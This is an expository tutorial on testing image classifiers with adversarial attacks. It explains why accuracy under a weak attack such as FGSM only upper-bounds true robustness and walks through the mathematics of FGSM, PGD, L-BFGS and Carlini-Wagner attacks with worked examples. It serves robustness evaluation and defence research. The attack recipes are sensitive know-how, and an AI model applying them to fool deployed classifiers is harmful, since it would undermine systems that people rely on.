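# Testing image classifiers on adversarially perturbed test sets, and why passing a weak attack proves little

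## What accuracy on a perturbed test set measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers usually judge it on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Researchers who worry about security or worst-case behaviour want to know how many of those images the classifier would still label correctly if someone altered each one slightly to make it fail.

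An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that the model misclassifies. An attack is a procedure that searches for one near a given image. The usual robustness test runs an attack on every image in the test set and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. That count depends on the attack as much as on the model, which is the main reason it is hard to interpret.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

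The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). A change too small to see does not alter what a picture shows, so a network that recognises objects well should keep its label under such a change. To test this expectation, they wrote the search for a counterexample as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, the problem is to find the change $r$ of smallest Euclidean length for which the network $f$ outputs $f(x+r)=l$, while every pixel of $x+r$ stays between 0 and 1.

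Nobody can compute exactly the smallest change to an image that makes a large network give it a chosen wrong label, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used a general-purpose numerical optimiser to approximate it. The method worked on every sample tried, on every network tested, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich".

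Researchers test classifiers with attacks because random changes almost never find the failures, even though these lie very close to ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. They suggested a comparison with the rational numbers, which a random draw practically never hits although there is one near every point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general problem with a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

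The examples computed for one network also caused errors in others. Szegedy and colleagues computed changes to digit images using one network, then enlarged them to a distortion of 0.1. A second network, trained on a separate half of the data, misclassified 43% of the changed images. Noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

### What an attack works with

A classifier first computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

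$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the model's label is the class with the largest one. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an image with correct label $y$. The common choice is $-\log p_y$, which is near 0 when the model puts almost all its probability on the right class and grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Many attacks instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (the input gradient), and change the pixels to increase the loss. For each pixel value, the input gradient gives how fast the loss would change if that value increased slightly.

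Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. Testers normally grant this access. Carlini and colleagues justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the reverse does not hold.

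An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. A robustness score counts any error, so the untargeted goal is the relevant one. However, Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses.

Finally there has to be a limit on the change, or the attack could simply swap in a picture of something else. The limit is the budget, $\varepsilon$, and it needs a norm, a way of measuring size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

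- $L_0$ is the number of pixels altered.
- $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, with no limit on how many pixels change.

The choice of norm matters. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_\infty$ size of 0.03, an $L_0$ size of all 1,024 pixels, and an $L_2$ size of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives an $L_\infty$ size of 1, the largest possible, an $L_0$ size of 1 pixel, and an $L_2$ size of about 1.73. The two perturbations are almost equal in $L_2$ size, but the first is much smaller by $L_\infty$ and much larger by $L_0$.

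The budget should be small enough that the right answer stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a strict version of this reasoning. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. The usual $L_\infty$ budgets are larger, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The looser justification for these is that people still see the same object. That argument fails when the budget is too large. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guess.

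### The test as a procedure

1. Fix the model $f$, a test set of $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a norm, and a budget $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the attack $A$ on each image. It returns an altered image $A(x_i)$ at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from $x_i$.
3. Run the model on $A(x_i)$ and compare its label with $y_i$.
4. Divide the number of correct labels by $N$.

The outcome is the accuracy under attack,

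$$\mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Papers normally report this figure beside the clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects both for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under attack. The most robust of them reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% under attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists an ordinary network with no defence that has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% under attack.

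Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which is easy to compare wrongly with accuracy under attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines the success rate as a share of the images the model classified correctly before the attack, and accuracy under attack as a share of the whole test set. If a model's accuracy falls from 71.0% to 42.2% under attack, it has lost 28.8 points, but the attack success rate is 28.8/71.0, or 40.6%.

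An attack can also accidentally make the model correctly classify an image that it originally got wrong, which can skew the count. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated success rates for some attacks without the matching clean images, and found that these estimates were 3.09 points too low on average for this reason. Testers can avoid this error by counting every image the model misclassifies before the attack as a failure, even if the model classifies the perturbed version correctly.

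### Why the result is an upper bound

What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that no change within the budget can make the model misclassify:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

The two formulas differ only inside the brackets. Accuracy under attack requires a correct label at one point near $x_i$, the one that the attack happened to return. True robust accuracy requires a correct label at every point within the budget. Since $A(x_i)$ is one of those points, an image that passes the second condition automatically passes the first. Each term of the second sum is therefore no larger than the matching term of the first, and adding up gives

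$$\mathrm{Rob}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every attack } A.$$

Every misclassified image that an attack returns is a real failure, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it. An image on which the attack fails may be safe, or it may have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Accuracy under any attack that stays within the perturbation budget, however weak, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack that returns every image unchanged, for example, gives a bound equal to the clean accuracy. If accuracy under attack is 0%, robust accuracy is also 0%.

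Checking every permitted change to an image would show whether any of them causes a misclassification, but this is infeasible for images of practical size. With whole-number pixel values, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or up to about $10^{3780}$ altered images per original.

Several attacks together give a tighter bound than any one of them if the tester counts an image as correct only when the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Two attacks that each leave 60% of the images correctly classified may together leave only 20%, if they succeed on different images.

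Testers can also drop the fixed budget and have the attack look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The distance an attack finds is still an upper bound on the true minimum. The share of images whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ gives the model's accuracy at that budget, and plotting this share for every $\varepsilon$ produces a curve. The curves of two models can cross, so which model looks more robust may depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved the $L_\infty$ budget away from RobustBench's reference value on ImageNet, all ten models they compared shifted by at least two places in the ranking.

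Even an accuracy curve averages over images, and as Jung and Szyller point out, a high average gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

### Two errors in one number

The reported accuracy can be off for two unrelated reasons. One is sampling error. The test set is a finite sample of the images the model might be used on, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a score of $p$ on $N$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At a score of 50%, that is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000.

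The other error is the amount by which the attack fell short, $\mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon) - \mathrm{Rob}(\varepsilon)$. It always raises the score, and a larger test set does not reduce it. Nobody can calculate it from the score. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the same gap in terms of loss and call it the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They contrast it with ordinary test loss, which is an unbiased estimate of the quantity people care about.

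*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help separate the two errors. It gives results for four defended ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images, with the same $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, under both PGD-100, which takes 100 small gradient steps, and the AutoAttack suite.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-100 | Under AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
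|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |

Because the images are the same, sampling cannot explain the last column. For ResNet-101, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for at least 43 images on which PGD-100 had found none, so the PGD-100 figure was at least 4.3 points too high for this set. This error differs between models, so there is no standard correction to subtract. The AutoAttack figures are only upper bounds and may also be too high by an unknown amount.

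These gaps are small because PGD-100 is already a fairly strong attack. They can be much larger when the original attack is weaker. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make it robust. In the original evaluations on CIFAR-10, a defence called PixelDefend had scored 75% under attack, and a network trained on adversarial examples had scored 47%. An attack that needs no gradients brought PixelDefend below 10%, while the lowest upper bound they could report for the other network was still just under 47%. The original scores had therefore ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

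### Goodfellow and Papernot's argument

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) applies software engineering's distinction between testing and verification to this problem. Engineers test a system by running it under various conditions and watching for defects. They verify it by producing a convincing argument that it will not misbehave across a very broad range of conditions. Machine learning had relied almost entirely on testing, and Goodfellow and Papernot called measuring accuracy on an adversarially perturbed test set the "natural way" to extend testing to adversarial examples.

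Their objection restates the upper bound from the previous pages as a lower bound on failures. If testing finds $n$ inputs on which a model fails, at least $n$ such inputs exist. Someone who depends on the model for security needs to know that at most $n$ exist, and no amount of testing can show that. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

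A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and changes every pixel once, may still fail under numerical optimisation attacks that need more computation, or under attacks that use saliency maps to pick out the most influential pixels. If an optimisation attack succeeds within the same budget, the earlier score was too high. A saliency-map attack typically changes a few pixels by more than an $L_\infty$ budget allows. Its success then reveals a weakness that the first test didn't cover, and the first score may still be right for the changes that test did cover.

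Goodfellow and Papernot also warned that a defence may score well simply because the researcher implemented the attack badly. Their remedy was CleverHans, a software library of reference attacks and defences, though I think they oversold it.

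## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that should increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. Training a network on adversarial examples requires constantly generating new ones, and the numerical optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used was too slow for that. FGSM was fast enough, and researchers also began using it to test classifiers.

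### Deriving the step

Write $L(x)$ for the loss on an image $x$ with its correct label held fixed, and $g$ for the gradient of $L$ at $x$. Over a short distance, the loss stays close to a straight-line extrapolation from $x$:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

FGSM picks the change $\delta$ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible while $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel value. Each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so one can maximise the terms separately. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the term equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which gives

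$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

The linearised loss therefore rises by $\varepsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is the largest increase that any change within the budget can produce.

For three pixel values with gradient $(2, -0.5, 0.01)$ and a budget of 0.1, the step is $(+0.1, -0.1, +0.1)$ and the predicted increase in loss is 0.251. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although it contributes only 0.001, because an $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel's change separately. After the step, testers usually clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

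With an $L_2$ budget, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. Researchers call this version the fast gradient method.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a model computes a score $w\cdot x$ from an image with $n$ pixel values, and the weights in $w$ have an average magnitude of $m$. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

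For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and an average weight magnitude of 0.05, the attack changes the score by about 4.8. If the score is the difference between two logits, that is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 44%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the average change in the score is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.09.

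Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, a tendency designers encourage because it makes networks easier to train. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

### An exact attack on logistic regression

There is one kind of model for which the straight-line extrapolation always leads to the worst possible change. Logistic regression separates two classes, which we can label $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and its loss is

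$$L(x) = \log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big).$$

This loss depends on the image only through $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the model is right. The FGSM step is $-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers that quantity by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the most any permitted change can. So if FGSM fails on an image, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. Accuracy under FGSM therefore equals the true robust accuracy.

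Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of the unmodified images wrong. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%, so the model's robust accuracy at that budget was about 1%.

The guarantee does not hold even for a linear model with more than two classes. Each wrong class has its own best direction of attack, and the loss gradient combines these directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each class. Usually no single perturbation is best for all the wrong classes.

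### The 2014 experiments

On the full ten-digit MNIST problem, the same paper again used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Each unit in the table's maxout networks outputs the largest of several linear functions. Units in a radial basis function (RBF) network respond strongly only near particular points.

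| Model | Dataset and budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network without hidden layers | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels, so it cannot be compared with the 8/255 used in later papers. Averaging the outputs of several networks hardly helped. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used only one member's gradient.

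Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version, and recomputed the perturbed images as the weights changed. This procedure is now called adversarial training. It reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of up to the same size had almost no effect, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

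These results were striking in 2014, but the 17.9% error rate shows only that robust accuracy was at most 82.1%. The test also used the same attack the network had been trained on. Training on a one-step attack can make a network resist that attack while leaving it vulnerable to other adversarial examples.

### Where the step breaks

Consider an image with a single pixel value, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1, and a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits, so the model is right while the margin is positive. Suppose it varies with the change $\delta$ as

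$$m(\delta) = 1 - 6\delta + 6\delta^2.$$

At $\delta = 0$ the slope of the margin is $-6$, so raising the pixel reduces the margin and increases the loss. FGSM therefore moves to $\delta = 1$.

| $\delta$ | Margin predicted from the slope at 0 | Actual margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | wrong |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 0.75 | −3.5 | −0.125 | wrong |
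| 1 | −5 | 1 | right |

The extrapolated margin at the end of the step is −5, but the actual margin is 1, the same as at the start, so the tester counts the image as robust. Yet the model is wrong for every $\delta$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, more than half of the permitted range. FGSM misses all of these failures because it always moves the full distance. It also does not check whether the step worked, so it never tries again. An attack that took smaller steps and recomputed the slope after each one would have found the failures.

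FGSM would have succeeded with a budget of 0.5, so the model looks vulnerable at the smaller budget and robust at the larger one. A model cannot truly be more robust at the larger budget, because that budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The effect is milder on real images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites FGSM error rates on ImageNet of around 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A sixteenfold increase in the budget barely increased the number of failures that the attack found.

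If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error of the linear extrapolation is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\|\delta\|_2^2$. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that, among perturbations of the same $L_\infty$ size, those with a smaller $L_2$ length therefore suit the linear approximation better. FGSM moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, which gives the greatest $L_2$ length the budget allows and so the largest bound on the error. That bound grows with $\varepsilon^2$, while the predicted gain in loss grows only with $\varepsilon$, so one would expect FGSM to work well at small budgets and less well at larger ones.

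Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) found roughly this on MNIST in *Evasion Attacks*. They attacked a small undefended network with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), running PGD for 20 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point.

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 points |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 points |
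| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 points |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 points |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 points |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 points |

At a budget of 0.15, PGD found adversarial examples for at least 2,773 of the 10,000 test images on which FGSM had found none. The difference shrinks again at 0.30 because FGSM by then breaks nearly every image too. Nobody had designed this network to resist attacks, so a large overestimate doesn't require a defence that interferes with the gradient. (If a defence makes the gradient exactly zero, FGSM does not move the image at all.)

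*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) compares the linearised model with the real network, using the $L_2$ version of the attack on a network that separates 0s from 1s. Under the linearised model, the single step should have reduced accuracy to 48.3%, but the real network still classified 63.0% of the images correctly. PGD reduced the real network's accuracy to 47.7%, while the linearised model would have classified 85.6% of the same PGD images correctly, so many of the real network's errors were at points where the linearised model predicted none.

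Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every region boundary on the line from an image to its successful FGSM example. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradients in those regions differed from the gradient at the original image by over 250% on average.

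They concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. I think that goes a little further than the measurement supports. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted the logits of one MNIST image along the FGSM direction and found that they followed nearly straight lines over long stretches. Both observations can be correct, because the change in a network's output along a line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along it, and the other parts can vary a great deal without affecting the result. The 250% figure is still a problem for a tester, because FGSM chooses every pixel's direction from the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient may have changed greatly before the step ends.

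Trying several distances in the same direction improves the attack with little extra computation. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, implements FGSM this way. It computes one gradient and then searches for the smallest step that makes the model fail. In the one-dimensional example, a fine enough search would stop just past 0.21. The search needs more runs of the model but no more gradients. With thousands of pixel values, it still covers only a single line, so it can miss failures in any other direction. Because some implementations search over distances and others take one fixed step, two papers reporting results "under FGSM" may have run different attacks.

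### Why testers use it, and where they stop

FGSM needs one gradient per image, which takes about as much compute as running the model forwards and backwards once. For the 10,000 MNIST test images, that is 10,000 gradients, against 200,000 for the 20-step PGD attack above. The basic version's only setting is $\varepsilon$, and it has no random element, so results are easy to reproduce. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a review, calls it the "de-facto first-pass benchmark" and adds that modern defences need stronger attacks with several steps. FGSM is a sensible first test, provided the tester moves on to a stronger attack when accuracy stays high.

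Some evaluations published in 2026 still tested only with FGSM. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, built a system that monitors a deployed classifier and retrains it when accuracy drops by more than 5%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, the original network's accuracy under FGSM was 33.43%. After adversarial training with 20-step PGD, it was between 82% and 84%, depending on the training budget. They concluded that the defence "robustifies the model". Some of the improvement is probably real, since training on PGD examples is a much better defence than most. But they tested the network with FGSM, a weaker attack than the PGD they trained it on, even though their training loop already contained the code for PGD.

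*A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) also relies on FGSM alone, to test a simulated quantum classifier. The classifier's accuracy on MNIST fell rapidly as the budget grew when the attack used the classifier's own gradients, but stayed largely stable when the attack used an ordinary neural network's gradients. The paper describes the second result as "strong robustness in the black-box setting", meaning against attackers who cannot see the model's weights. The result supports only the narrower claim that one-step examples from that ordinary network rarely fool the quantum classifier. An attacker without the weights could still try other source networks or more than one step, and the first experiment had already found adversarial examples within the same budgets.

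Combining FGSM with an even weaker test overstates robustness further. *DistributedEstimator* (2026), on another kind of quantum network, gives a robustness score that averages accuracy under FGSM and under random Gaussian noise. A model with 35% accuracy under FGSM and 95% under noise would score 65%, although its robust accuracy could not exceed 35%.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives medical classifiers a security score in which FGSM counts for 35%. One model, which classifies breast tumours from measurements of cell images, consists of decision trees and so has no gradient to compute. The test uses a direction from a separate logistic regression instead. The model got full marks for FGSM and 90.41 out of 100 overall, which puts it in the "production" band. With no marks for FGSM, its total would have been 55.41, in the "not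 recommended" band. Eniolade acknowledges that the model may resist the attack, or that the direction from the logistic regression may have been no better than noise, and that the evaluation doesn't show which.

Other recent evaluations use FGSM as one attack among several. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs FGSM and PGD on MNIST at every budget from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, and adds an optimisation attack that searches for the smallest successful $L_2$ change. Running both gradient attacks at the same budgets takes more computation, but it shows how many failures FGSM missed at each budget.

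## Iterative and optimisation-based attacks

FGSM perturbs an image in a single step, using one gradient. An attack can instead take many short steps and compute a new gradient after each one, or use a numerical optimiser to search for the perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues did before FGSM existed. Both approaches need more computation than FGSM but find adversarial examples that it misses.

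### Many small signed steps

The simplest iterative attack is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe as FGSM applied repeatedly with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big[x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big].$$

In each round, the attack computes the gradient at the current image $x_k$, not at the original. It moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that should increase the loss. Clipping then resets any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale and ran $\min(\varepsilon+4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ rounds, or 10 rounds when $\varepsilon = 8$.

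Clipping is a special case of projection, which replaces a point outside a permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an $L_2$ budget, projection shortens any change longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$ and keeps its direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began each run at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. A tester can then restart the attack from other random points and count the image as correctly classified only if every run fails. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more natural. The usual name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

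In the one-pixel example from the last section, the margin was $m(\delta) = 1 - 6\delta + 6\delta^2$, and FGSM jumped from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, skipping all the values in between where the classifier fails. An iterative attack with a step of 0.25 moves first to $\delta = 0.25$, where the margin is −0.125, so it succeeds on the first step. The slope there is −3, so if the attack continues, the next step reaches $\delta = 0.5$, where the margin is lowest and the slope is zero.

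The step size matters, though. With a step of 0.8, the attack moves to $\delta = 0.8$, where the margin is 0.04 and the model is still right. The slope there is positive, so the next step goes back to 0, and the attack alternates between these two points forever. With a step of 0.6, it alternates between 0.6, where the model is wrong, and 0, where it is right. With this step, an implementation that returns only its last image would report success after an odd number of steps and failure after an even number. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench* and noted that many return the last image they reach, which is not necessarily the best.

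Steps can also be too small to cover the permitted range. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel value by up to 0.4. A value that starts at one edge of its range may need to move by 0.6 to reach the other. Hummel and colleagues' 20 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.2, so their PGD results at a budget of 0.3 probably understate the attack's strength.

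### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

The basic iterative method and PGD maximise the loss within a fixed $\varepsilon$. Other attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Cinà and colleagues call the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. In the one-pixel example, an ideal minimum-norm attack returns $\delta \approx 0.211$, where the margin first reaches zero, without using the budget of 1 as an input.

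One run over the test set gives the whole accuracy curve from the first section, because accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. The tester records a distance of 0 if the model misclassifies the unmodified image, and an infinite distance if the attack never succeeds. For five images with distances 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12, clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy at a budget of 0.03 is 40%, and accuracy at 0.06 is 20%. The curve cannot rise as the budget grows, so it avoids the absurd result FGSM gave in the one-pixel example.

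The curve is valid only for the norm used to measure the attack's distances. An attack that minimises $L_2$ length may concentrate most of the change in a few pixels and exceed an $L_\infty$ budget that a more even change would have met.

A tester can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it at several budgets and searching for the smallest one that works. Cinà and colleagues did this for PGD and similar attacks, and several of these attacks ranked above ones designed to minimise the perturbation norm.

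### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest change $r$ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label $l$. An optimiser that follows gradients cannot handle this condition directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. So Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a loss that is small when the network gives label $l$ a high probability:

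$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l) \qquad \text{with every pixel of } x+r \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The attack runs as follows.

1. Choose the wrong label $l$ and a value for the constant $c$.
2. Minimise the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS. This general-purpose optimiser uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and it keeps each variable between fixed limits.
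3. Check whether the network labels $x+r$ as $l$.
4. Change $c$ and repeat, keeping the closest image that worked.

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises distance from the original image. A large $c$ keeps the result close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, while a small $c$ changes the label but moves the image further than necessary. The closest adversarial example should therefore come from the largest $c$ that still works. The 2013 paper describes a search for the smallest, which looks like a slip. Carlini and Wagner describe the same step as a search for the value that gives the shortest distance.

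This procedure returns only an approximation because the loss of a neural network is not convex, so the optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. With a convex loss, it would give the exact answer.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of adding a distance to a weighted penalty, but changed the penalty, the way of keeping pixels valid, and the optimiser. For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, their $L_2$ attack solves

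$$\text{minimise over } w:\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

While any other class has a higher logit than the target class, the penalty $f$ equals the gap between the highest logit and the target's. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting used for the main results, $f$ falls to zero once the target's logit equals the highest of the others. After that, only the distance matters, so making the network more confident in its mistake doesn't improve the objective. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed all the others by at least $\kappa$.

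The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, lies between −1 and 1, so $x'$ lies between 0 and 1 for any value of $w$. The attack can therefore adjust $w$ freely without clipping pixels. Carlini and Wagner were concerned that clipping would disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, but clipping made little difference in their tests. With the best penalty and random targets on MNIST, the average distance was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with ordinary clipping after each step.

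In this formula $c$ multiplies the penalty, so it has the opposite effect to $c$ in the L-BFGS attack. The attack fails if $c$ is too small and perturbs the image more than necessary if $c$ is too large. In the one-pixel example, minimising $\delta^2 + c\max(m(\delta),0)$ with $c = 0.1$ gives $\delta = 0.1875$, where the margin is still 0.086 and the model still classifies the image correctly. Once $c$ reaches about 0.122, the minimum is at $\delta \approx 0.211$, the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

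An exact minimiser would stay at 0.211 for every larger $c$, but an optimiser that takes finite steps does not, because a heavy penalty makes its first moves too large. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, though at greater distances. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable.

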